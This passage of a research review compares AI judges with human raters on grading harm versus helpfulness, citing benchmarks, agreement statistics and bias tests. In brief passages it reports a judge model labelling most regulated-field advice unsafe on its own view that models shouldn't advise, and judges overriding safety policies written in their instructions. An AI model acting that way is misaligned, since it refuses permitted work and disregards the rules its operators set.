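The judges used little of the scale, which may be one cause of the low agreement. The median general model's scores varied less than half as much as the human ones, and some adapted models gave nearly every answer the top mark. Stretching the scores to match the human distribution hardly improved agreement, so the judges were also ranking the answers differently from the human raters. Adding a few human-rated examples to the prompt raised the correlation between human scores and those of Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, from 0.11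 to 0.18.

These correlations are poor for every kind of quality. Completeness, the criterion closest to depth, had the highest correlation and clarity had the lowest. The differences are small, but they don't fit the idea that judges find depth especially hard.

These results also don't show that the judges were at fault. The published data merge the 15 annotators into a single set of ratings, so nobody can calculate how often the annotators agreed with each other. If two annotators' ratings also correlated at about 0.1, the judges would agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

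Language probably matters too. In the eight-language test, judges agreed with each other more than they agreed with people, by margins ranging from 0.005 in Telugu to 0.227 in Bengali. Findings from one of these languages may not hold in another, let alone in English.

### Comparisons with little or no gap

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a training method that puts harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the resulting answers, and four computer science students also compared pairs of answers to check its verdicts. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with the students, for two sets of prompts and two models that wrote the answers.

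| Prompts | Model that wrote the answers | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 89% |
| SafeRLHF | Mistral 7B | 94% | 92% |
| WildGuard | Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 81% |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B | 86% | 84% |

Agreement was higher on harmlessness every time, but only by one or two points. The paper doesn't report how many comparisons the students made or how often they agreed with each other. Even if they had compared answers to all 500 test prompts in each set, chance could easily produce a two-point difference. The choice of prompts mattered more, with agreement on both criteria about eight points lower on WildGuard than on SafeRLHF.

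A third set of prompts tested honesty instead of harmlessness. GPT-4o agreed with the students more often on honesty (86%) than on helpfulness (76%) for Llama's answers, but less often on honesty (78%) than on helpfulness (86%) for Mistral's. These differences therefore weren't caused by a stable property of the criteria.

The small gap on harmlessness may reflect the kind of answers the students saw. On SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o gave Llama's answers an average harmlessness score of 9.62 out of 10 before the training and 9.90 after. Few of the pairs can have contrasted a refusal with plainly dangerous instructions, the contrast that makes many safety benchmarks easy. The training was also meant to improve both harmlessness and helpfulness. If the same answer was often better on both, a judge that picked the better answer overall would agree with people on both criteria without distinguishing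 between them.

### Safety data on which judges do badly

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the strongest evidence against the common view that helpfulness is harder to grade than harm. It introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings, and tested 11 models on it. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on whether answers follow instructions and 0.72 on whether summaries are faithful to their sources. Its kappa was 0.49 on toxic messages and 0.01 on medical safety.

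The result was even worse on DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. GPT-4o's kappa ranged from −0.20 to −0.24 across three versions of the data, which is worse than chance. People didn't agree closely either. On the two versions with a figure for human agreement, the kappas between one person's ratings and the combined ratings were 0.27 and 0.32.

Refusals explain part of the poor performance. Models often declined to label sensitive material, or gave an explanation with no label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each missing label with a random one. Random labels pull kappa towards zero, so they could account for much of the result on medical safety. But they don't tend to push it below zero, and all six models in the main results scored below zero on the largest version of DICES. The judges seem to have followed a different rule from the human raters,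 although an error in matching the labels would produce the same pattern.

JUDGE-BENCH isn't a controlled comparison of harm and quality, because each dataset has its own texts, raters and scales. But it refutes the claim that AI judges are reliable on harm in general. It also gives reason to be cautious about studies that rely on students or crowd workers, because on graded scales all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts, like the models, may rely more on surface features.

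Biskupski and Kleber (2026) report a much more favourable figure in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. They tested 37 general models as judges, and the best, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that were correct with the share of items deserving a flag that received one, and a perfect score is 1.

The test had 534 items, of which 416 concerned harm or security, such as illegal activity, leaked personal information and damage to a brand. The other 118 concerned an easy form of correctness, in which judges either compared an answer with a reference or decided whether two short statements meant the same thing. A judge could do both well without knowing the subject, so the high overall score is weak evidence of how well judges grade correctness in general.

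One person labelled all 534 items, so agreement between human raters can't be measured, and the score shows how closely the judges matched that person's view of harm. The written definition of harm seems to have mattered a great deal. Biskupski and Kleber also tested four models trained specifically to detect unsafe content. On average, all four did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a modest-sized general model that was given a definition in its prompt. The specialised models did especially badly on categories outside their training, such as damage to a brand.

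### Psychiatric experts and the effect of mostly safe answers

Expert raters are rarer, because their time is expensive. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, recruited three people with psychiatric training to rate responses to 1,000 people seeking mental health support. Each person's message had ten responses, nine from language models and one from a human. The experts and four AI judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored every response from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. The dataset, MentalAlign-70k, has 70,000 ratings from each judge.

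Badawi and colleagues first averaged each responder's scores over all 1,000 conversations. They then measured whether a judge ranked the responders as the experts did, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E)

Here B is the variation between responders, E is the remaining variation, which comes from inconsistency between raters, and k is the number of raters. An ICC of 1 means perfect consistency. Like a correlation, it is not affected by a constant difference between the raters.

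The table shows the ICC and the mean squared error, each averaged over the four judges. The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between a judge's scores and the experts' scores, so lower is better. The spread is the difference between the experts' average scores for the best and worst language models.

| Attribute | Spread | ICC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 1.44 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
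| Guidance | 1.44 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Empathy | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Helpfulness | 1.52 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Understanding | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Relevance | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Judges graded safety worst of all the attributes when agreement was measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), contrary to the common view, but best when mean squared error was used on the same ratings.

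The narrow spread of scores explains the low ICC. The experts gave every language model an average safety score between 4.46 and 4.96, so there was little difference to detect. When average scores are this close, even small inconsistencies lower the ICC sharply. The three attributes with the narrowest spread also have the three lowest ICCs. The estimates are also very uncertain because each calculation included only nine responders. For Claude's safety scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.96.

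The low error on safety doesn't show that the judges are skilled either. The experts' average safety score was about 4.7, so a judge that gave every response a 5 would overrate safety by only about 0.3 points on average. The real judges came close to doing that, with average safety scores between 4.85 and 4.97. Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges can't yet grade safety reliably. The ratings don't settle whether they can, because neither statistic shows whether the judges caught the few unsafe responses.

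The ICC for empathy is high, while Aquilina and colleagues found that no judge exceeded an alpha of 0.57 on any empathy criterion. The results differ largely because the ICC uses averages over 1,000 conversations, which cancel most of the random error in a judge's scores, while alpha includes the error on every single reply. The ICC is also not lowered when judges score consistently higher than experts, and these judges scored empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points higher. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank chatbots by empathy but too inconsistent to grade one reply. Training on AI feedback depends on grading single replies well, since it rewards individual answers.

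### A weak judge or a disputed criterion

When a judge and a person disagree, the judge may have misread the answer, or people may differ on the criterion. Comparing the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other helps, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other. If two people's scores correlate at 0.36, a judge that perfectly captured what they have in common would correlate with each of them at √0.36, or 0.60. A judge that correlates with each of them at only 0.36 has roughly as much error as one human rater. The judges in the delusion study may have been in this position on empathy. They were no worse than people, but a better judge could still have agreed with people more.

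Raters also disagree for more than one reason. They may be careless or unsure where "somewhat" ends and "very" begins. An average over many raters then gives a sound standard, and a judge that departs from it is wrong. But raters may also want different things. If one person welcomes unsolicited advice and another resents it, the average of their scores represents neither view. A judge whose scores consistently match one view will look unreliable, even if it applies its criterion perfectly.

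A single round of ratings can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same people to rate the same answers again weeks later would help, because careless raters would contradict themselves while raters with settled views would repeat their scores. The problem applies to harm as much as quality. On DICES, raters agreed about safety no more than the raters in the delusion study agreed about empathy.

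## Why the two tasks differ: human disagreement and simple models

People disagree about some criteria more than others, but part of that disagreement comes from how researchers design the task. Harm tests and quality tests usually differ in four ways, and each could make the same rater, human or AI, look more reliable on harm.

- Format: harm tests often ask for a yes or no, while quality tests ask for a ranking or a score.
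- Distance: the good and bad answers in a harm test are often much further apart.
- Amount to check: one sentence can settle that an answer is harmful, but an answer is correct and complete only if every claim holds and nothing important is missing.
- Missing information: the quality of an answer may depend on facts that the judge doesn't have, such as what the user wanted.

### Detecting harm and ranking it

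In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected human judgments of harm as both labels and rankings. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot with weak safeguards, wrote several answers to each of about 17,000 provocative questions. A team of about 70 crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each question by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness.

| Task | Agreement between crowdworkers | Agreement corrected for chance | Accuracy of a trained model |
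|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling harm, yes or no | 81.68% | 0.63 | 95.62% |
| Ranking by harmlessness | 60.91% | 0.22 | 74.37% |
| Ranking by helpfulness | 62.39% | 0.25 | 78.13% |

The correction for chance uses the actual split of labels (45% safe, 55% unsafe) and assumes an even split for the rankings. The last column comes from two models that Ji and colleagues trained on a smaller release of the data. One model did both harm tasks, and its accuracy was 21 points lower when ranking answers than when labelling them.

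Crowdworkers agreed much more on harm than on helpfulness only when they labelled answers for harm. When they ranked answers by harmlessness, they agreed slightly less than they did on helpfulness, even though the rules should have made the harmlessness ranking easier by requiring every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one.

For the helpfulness ranking, crowdworkers were told to ignore correctness and consider only whether an answer gave the questioner what they wanted, even if that was a plan for a crime. The agreement figure is therefore weak evidence of how well people would rank answers by accuracy.

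Some of the apparent advantage of the yes-or-no format may come instead from a checklist that the rankings lacked. In the first two weeks, crowdworkers judged harm as a single question, and Ji and colleagues rejected every batch. They then split the question into 14 categories, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%.

Labels and rankings also measure different things. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 4,200 answers that crowdworkers had picked as the less harmful of two in Anthropic's 2022 preference data. It found that 43.7% were still harmful and had been picked only because the alternative was worse. A harm detector would label both answers in such a pair harmful, but ranking them requires judging which is more harmful.

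A yes-or-no format may also help graders agree on correctness. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), health experts reached a kappa of 0.764 when they graded accuracy with intermediate categories and 0.873 when they could only choose accurate or inaccurate. The two figures come from different samples, so the format may not account for the whole rise.

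*SalamahBench* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, because the same annotators labelled the safety of the same 1,440 Arabic answers using two classes and using three. Their kappa was 0.714 with two classes and 0.598 with three. But Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, fell only from 0.721 to 0.701. The apparent drop in agreement on a finer scale therefore depends heavily on the statistic.

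When almost every label is the same, kappa can make the easier format look worse. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), kappa was close to zero on yes-or-no checks, but weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.50 on a five-point scale of cultural sensitivity.

### When the format is the same

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gap can persist even when raters use one scale for everything, which would mean that format isn't its only cause. However, the two studies point in opposite directions.

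Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had people rate sentences from 1 to 7 for toxicity and for sentiment. People agreed less on toxicity (alpha 0.68) than on sentiment (0.86). The researchers then ran ten AI judges with three prompts and four scales, making 120 combinations for each criterion. The judges' scores differed from the human average by more than half a point per sentence in 83% of the toxicity combinations, but in only 3% of the sentiment ones. Sentiment isn't the same as helpfulness, but the result shows that harm isn't inherently easier to grade on a scale.

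Judges overrated toxicity when the scale ran from −3 to 3, by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the seven-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between mild and severe. Longer prompts that spelled out the scores reduced the effect.

The other study found that AI judges agreed with humans more closely on harm than on helpfulness. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six AI judges score 25 items from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the average human score with the average AI score, using a form of the intraclass correlation that also falls when judges score consistently too high or too low. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation was 0.862 for toxicity, 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for the general questions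 in MT-Bench.

Changing the scale moved these figures much less than changing the benchmark did. Toxicity stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 on all three scales, and MT-Bench between 0.47 and 0.57. But the scale affected judges' consistency more on MT-Bench. When the same judge scored the same items on all three scales, the correlation between its scores averaged 0.74 for MT-Bench and 0.95 for toxicity.

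### Raters who draw the line in different places

Raters can still disagree on a yes-or-no question if they apply different rules. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. The method first lists which concepts appear in a text, such as a mention of a weapon or a refusal by the model. It then fits a simple set of rules to one rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject". Comparing two raters' rules shows where their policies differ.

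To check the method, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The fitted rules showed the difference correctly. They then applied the method to 350 of the DICES conversations, each labeled for safety by 123 people.

Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the model's reply was fine. Others ran into a gap in the policy, which didn't specify whether a model may change the subject instead of objecting to a harmful remark. Some differences between groups of raters may reflect their values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice, and the model replied kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call this unsafe.

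These causes need different remedies. Clearer instructions would help raters who misread the task. A more detailed policy would settle whether changing the subject is acceptable, but neither remedy would make people with different values agree.

AI judges also disagree with each other about what is unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and any two models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the answers.

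### A simple model of distance

The size of the difference between two answers also affects how often a judge ranks them correctly. Suppose each answer has a true quality, and the judge perceives that quality plus some random noise. The noise is independent for each answer and follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the better answer is ahead by d, the judge perceives a difference of d plus the difference between two noise terms. That combined noise has a standard deviation of s√2, because the variances of independent errors add. The judge ranks the pair correctly when the perceived difference is above zero, which has probability

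P = Φ(d / (s√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised this kind of model for human comparisons. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives a general version in which the noise can differ between the two items.

The table takes s = 1 and also shows how often two equally noisy, independent judges would give the same ranking.

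| Distance d | Judge ranks the pair correctly | Two judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% |

A judge with constant skill and noise will score 98% on a harm test whose pairs are 3 units apart and 64% on a helpfulness test whose pairs are 0.5 units apart.

The model also explains why labelling harm can be much easier than ranking it. Suppose two answers are on the unsafe side of the line between safe and unsafe, one 3 units from the line and the other 3.5. A judge that compares each answer with the line correctly labels both unsafe more than 99% of the time. But the judge ranks them correctly only 64% of the time, because they are just 0.5 units apart. The yes-or-no format helps in this example because each answer is much farther from the line than from the other answer.

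That advantage disappears for answers near the line. A judge would correctly label an answer 0.5 units from the line only 69% of the time, and less often if different judges put the line in different places. *BabelSafe* (2026) shows a similar drop among people. Individual annotators matched the dataset's safety labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% on answers that its builders had deliberately placed near the policy boundary.

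*Paved with True Intents* (2026) had annotators grade prompts on a four-point scale of harm. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, so the paper merged the scale into a yes-or-no label. Merging hides a disagreement only when both grades become the same label, and fresh annotation still changed the label of 27.5% of the prompts.

### Evidence that distance matters

Real judges follow the pattern that the model predicts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 directly compare pairs of chatbot answers with known reference scores. Its accuracy rose steadily from 66.3% on pairs with a small difference in score to 94.1% on pairs with a large one.

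Scoring answers one at a time made small differences between them harder to detect. GPT-5 could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, so 59.8% of 7,000 pairs ended in a tie. With each unresolved tie counted as half right, its accuracy was 60.5% using separate scores and 80.6% when it compared the same answers directly. Comparison helped here, but in BeaverTails, ranking harm was much less reliable than labelling it. The results differ because a yes-or-no harm label doesn't require telling two harmful answers apart, whereas helpfulness scores have to separate two good answers and can be too coarse to do so.

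Other judges also score quality in a narrow band. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judges gave rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 and often gave preferred answers more than 8. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found the same difficulty in judging whether passages were relevant to a search. When models compared two passages, they declared more ties as the passages got closer in quality, but they rarely picked the worse one.

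Harm may also be easier to grade because harm detection usually pools answers to different questions, which can differ more than the two answers to one question in a helpfulness comparison. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across 5,000 prompts, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the agreement came from prompts on which every answer was good or every answer was bad.

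The best evidence that distance affects both criteria comes from an older paper, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models. It describes one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. Human raters had recorded how much better the preferred answer in each pair was. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on its own criterion.

| Preferred answer, according to people | Safety | Helpfulness |
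|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Both models were close to guessing on the closest pairs. The safety model led by 13.6 points on the most distinct pairs but by only 1.3 overall. The safety test must have contained a larger share of close pairs, which hid most of the safety model's advantage. Meta's researchers also report that human raters agreed more on distinct pairs.

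Distance doesn't fully explain the table, because accuracy was higher on safety at every level. The noise model allows two explanations. "Significantly better" may mean a larger difference on safety, where one answer may refuse and the other give dangerous instructions, or the safety model may have been less noisy. The most distinct pairs were about 2.2 apart on safety and 1.2 apart on helpfulness, in units of each model's own noise. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the difference (d) to the noise (s), so we can't tell from these figures whether d or s differed between the tasks.

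The grading-scale results also suggest that the MT-Bench items were closer together than the toxicity items. On the 0–5 scale, the average AI score differed from the average human score by 0.43 points on MT-Bench and 0.65 on toxicity, yet the intraclass correlation was much lower on MT-Bench. The safety ratings in the mental health study by Badawi and colleagues had the same problem.

### One violation and many claims

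Distance reduces quality to a single number, but a judge often has to inspect an answer piece by piece. One explicit instruction for hurting someone makes an answer harmful, whatever else it contains. Oesterling and colleagues write that "safety is one-sided". Unsafe features are easier to list than everything that can make a text safe, so under their fitted rules, a text is safe unless some feature counts against it.

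Rules of this kind reproduced 91% of the human labels on BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, but only 77% on WildGuardMix, a broader safety dataset. The researchers built the one-sidedness into the rules, so the results fit the idea but don't test it against an alternative.

Correctness and completeness are harder to check. The annotation guide in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the example of a list of the world's ten tallest mountains, which "must be error-free and should not omit or add any items". A judge has to verify all ten names and also know whether a taller mountain is missing, because the text itself doesn't show the omission.

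Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and a judge checks each one with 95% accuracy. If its errors are independent, the chance that it checks all 20 correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each claim. Real errors tend to come together, since a judge that misunderstands a subject will get several claims wrong at once. This makes a perfect check more likely than 36%, but small error rates still add up over a long answer.

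This calculation doesn't by itself make harm easier to grade than correctness. One false claim makes an answer incorrect, just as one violation makes it harmful. Calling an answer safe is a claim about everything in it. In BeaverTails, an answer counted as safe only if crowdworkers cleared it in all 14 categories of harm. The asymmetry is between finding a fault and confirming that there is none, and grading either harm or correctness can involve both tasks.

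A judge can miss a fault or raise a false alarm about a sentence that is fine, and the two tasks differ in how often each error occurs. The table gives illustrative error rates for an answer of 20 sentences, again assuming independent errors.

| Assumed error rates per sentence | Faultless answer passes | Answer with one fault fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates: 5% false alarms, 5% misses | 36% | 98% |
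| Overt harm: 0.1% false alarms, 5% misses | 98% | 95% |
| Subtle factual error: 1% false alarms, 40% misses | 82% | 67% |

With equal error rates, the judge almost always rejects a faulty answer but also rejects most good ones. It can easily tell overtly harmful answers from harmless ones because the two rarely look alike. Subtle factual errors are hard to detect because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one.

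The argument therefore applies to finding overt harm, but not to certifying safety in general. To call medical advice safe, a judge has to rule out subtle factual errors, such as a wrong dose, as well as open threats, so the third row of the table applies to harm too.

Harmful answers also tend to contain more than one fault. An answer that complies with a dangerous request may be harmful in every paragraph. If a judge independently misses each of five harmful sentences 40% of the time, it misses all five only about 1% of the time. This fits the results of RewardBench 2, where models did better on answers that were off topic throughout than on answers with one false detail.

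Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their error analysis. AI and human scores typically differed widely when the right score depended on the judge recognising a single factual claim or niche detail. The scores were closer when the relevant evidence was spread through the text.

### Information that isn't in the answer

A careful judge can still fail if it lacks a fact that the verdict depends on. Suppose the better answer to a question depends on what the person asking wants, and 70% of people who ask it want a quick fix while 30% want a full explanation. A judge that reads only the question and two answers can be right for at most 70% of them. Averaging verdicts from many such judges would reduce noise, but it couldn't raise this limit.

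A judge may also not know the correct answer. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave judges the verified answers to very difficult questions, the judges marked other answers correct or incorrect with 96.5% accuracy, though most of the labels used to measure this accuracy came from the judges' own consensus.

Li and colleagues suggest that missing context and references explain the low agreement between people and AI judges on summaries, MT-Bench and factual questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the graduate students agreed with each other on the same items. The average of the twelve students' scores had a reliability of 0.93 for summaries and 0.90 for MT-Bench, compared with 0.57 and 0.63 for the average of the six AI judges' scores. Part of that gap comes from averaging over more raters, but twelve similar judges would still reach only about 0.73 and 0.77. The students may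 have brought relevant knowledge of their own, or the judges may have used the available information less consistently.

Harm can depend on outside information just as much, as with the financial advice in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Even within hate speech, some questions take more interpretation than others. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people's agreement (alpha) was 0.724 on whether a comment was insulting but 0.553 on whether it was dehumanising. For nine language models, the figures were 0.842 and 0.723.

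Annotators often disagreed about harms to disabled people even when they had only two labels to choose from. In *DisaBench* (2026), they labelled answers harmful or safe, and their average kappa was only 0.31, with a range from 0.10 to 0.72. They disagreed most often about the denial of human rights and about harmful advice related to a person's identity, where a third of the cases were disputed. Whether such advice is harmful can depend on how it would affect the person who receives it, which may not be clear from the text.

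Raters can disagree even when they follow the same written rules. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes a test in which a second radiologist relabelled 865 answer options using the same rules as the first, without seeing the first labels. The two agreed on 79.4% of the labels for unsafe options, but on only 59.8% of those for high-risk options and 61.7% of those for contradictions. If both raters had used each label equally often, 59.8% would correspond to a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.20. Both were specialists, so a lack of general medical knowledge doesn't explain the disagreement. They may have needed more detail about each case, or a rule that set a clearer threshold for risk.

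### How to tell the causes apart

A short distance, a long checklist and a missing fact all lower accuracy, so an overall score can't show which of them caused a gap. To find out, a researcher has to change one while holding the others constant.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result if the cause explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Collect labels and rankings for harm and quality on the same answers | The gap disappears when both criteria use the same format |
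| Distance | Select pairs that are equally far apart on both criteria | Judges are equally accurate on harm and quality at each distance |
| Amount to check | Add sound claims to answers while keeping the same fault | Judges wrongly reject or accept more answers on quality, but still find overt harm |
| Missing information | Give judges the user's aims, the true answer or the relevant standard | Quality judgments improve more than they do when researchers add more judges |

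BeaverTails only partly tests the effect of format. When crowdworkers ranked answers on both harm and helpfulness, the gap in agreement disappeared. But they never labelled answers helpful or unhelpful, so nobody knows whether a yes-or-no format would have raised agreement on helpfulness to 82% as well.

It is hard to find a common unit for distance. Raters in the Llama 2 project used the same words for both criteria, but "significantly better" may not mean the same amount of difference on safety as on helpfulness. Rerunning a judge on the same answers gives an estimate of its noise, which can serve as the unit, but this estimate misses any mistake the judge makes every time.

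A reference answer supplies a missing fact, but it also reduces the work of checking, since the judge can compare two texts instead of solving the problem. If accuracy rises, either change could be responsible. Marking the sentence that needs checking, without revealing whether it is true, would reduce the work without supplying the fact. If the judge still fails, it probably lacks the knowledge to assess the sentence, but if it succeeds, it had the knowledge and had overlooked the sentence.

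## Tests of how far harm judges can be trusted

A judge can score well on a harm test by recognising refusals, disclaimers or alarming words, without understanding what makes an answer harmful. Harder tests change an answer's language, wording or usefulness and check whether the judge's verdict changes when it should.

### Judges that match human raters

Some of the best evidence in favour of harm judges comes from *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored each text from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, such as physical harm, privacy and medical misinformation, using instructions that described every score. Three people then scored 80 of the texts in the same way. The sample was balanced to cover both reasoning and final answers, and the different ways either can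 be unsafe.

The judges agreed with people about harm at least as much as people agreed with each other. Everyone rated the same texts with the same scale and instructions, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. For reasoning, the average kappa was 0.71 between a judge and a person, compared with 0.62 between two people. For final answers, the figures were 0.74 and 0.68.

The kappas are probably inflated. Each rater gave 1,600 scores on only 80 texts, and many of the scores were easy to decide. A text about poisoning someone clearly doesn't infringe copyright, for example, and agreement on such points raises kappa for both judges and people. The comparison between judges and people is more informative than either figure alone.

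Two smaller checks also favour the judges. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a judge and one human annotator on whether 185 responses complied unsafely with a request. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that the majority vote of three judges matched human labels about 94% of the time, on samples of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. Both checks deliberately included a far higher share of harmful answers than normal use would produce.

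### The same answer in six languages

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether judges keep their verdicts when only the language changes. They translated 356 English prompts and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. Of these, 300 concerned advice or decisions in fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence and other overt harms. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself across the six languages, measured by alpha.

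| Judge | Violence: safety | Violence: helpfulness | Advice: safety | Advice: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.93 | undefined | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Command A | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Judges were clearly more consistent in grading safety when the harm was overt than when it depended on context. Gemini's alpha on safety was 0.80 for violence but 0.46 for advice, and every other judge with a defined alpha showed a similar drop. But on the violence prompts, five of the six judges were even more consistent on helpfulness than on safety. Their raw agreement shows the same pattern, so it isn't just a side effect of correcting for chance when nearly all the answers are safe.

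Refusals were common in the violence set and probably explain much of this reversal. The judges recognised them consistently, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.99, and recognising a complete refusal is enough to grade its helpfulness. The violence results therefore provide little evidence of how judges would grade helpfulness or harm in answers that comply.

These alphas measure consistency, not accuracy. GPT-4o-mini gave every advice answer the same safety verdict in all six languages, so its alpha was undefined and its verdicts could not separate good advice from bad.

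The researchers also had a model rewrite each English advice answer in ten ways. Gemini's alpha on safety across these versions was only 0.34. But some rewrites made the advice more confident or more cautious, and a judge that checks for disclaimers could reasonably change its verdict.

### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

The six judges also differed on what counts as unsafe, despite receiving the same written criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice answers unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. The other judges passed many more of them.

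Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges follow the definition of harm in their instructions. They kept the text the same, changed the safety policy, for example by permitting a category of content that judges normally flag, and counted how many verdicts changed. The judges mostly kept to the definition they had learned in training, even when their instructions contradicted it.

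Giving the judges new facts had more effect than giving them new rules. One set of 194 prompts contained slang or references to events from after July 2024, which most of the judges had probably not seen in training. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, while explanations of unrelated terms made little difference. An explanation only adds missing knowledge, whereas a new policy has to override what the judge learned in training.

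Biskupski and Kleber found that a general model with a definition in its prompt beat specialised harm detectors, but that definition may have been close to what the model had already learned. So a bank or a school with unusual rules can't assume that a judge will apply them just because they are in the prompt.

### Apologies, length and layout

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) examined whether features of an answer unrelated to safety affect judges' safety verdicts. It tested 11 judges, now several generations old, on 2,303 pairs of answers. In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that also contained an apology. The harmful content was identical, so the right verdict was a tie.

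Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest margin. Command R favoured the other copy by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. Models often apologise when they refuse, so in ordinary test data an apology is a good sign that an answer is safe. A judge that relied on apologies instead of the substance of the answer would therefore still agree with people most of the time.

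Apologies had a smaller effect when the two answers came from different models, as in a normal comparison. Adding them to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. The order of the answers shifted win rates by up to 29 points. Making answers longer without adding information moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, although judges of quality often favour longer answers.

A judge's rate of agreement with human annotators didn't predict how much apologies affected its verdicts. Llama 3 70B had one of the highest rates, at 71%, but favoured apologetic copies by 66 points. Command R Plus had one of the lowest, at 62%, but was hardly affected by apologies.

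These agreement rates are low for a task that judges supposedly do well. On material about child sexual abuse, two expert annotators agreed on 97% of the pairs, while the best judge matched their verdicts on 78%. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, which encouraged annotators to pick the better of two equally safe answers but required judges to declare a tie.

A panel of three judges with partly opposite biases was more robust than most single judges, though apologies and answer order still affected it. Answers from deliberate attacks are even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports near-chance accuracy for specialised harm judges on these answers, but its sample included only answers that another judge had already flagged.

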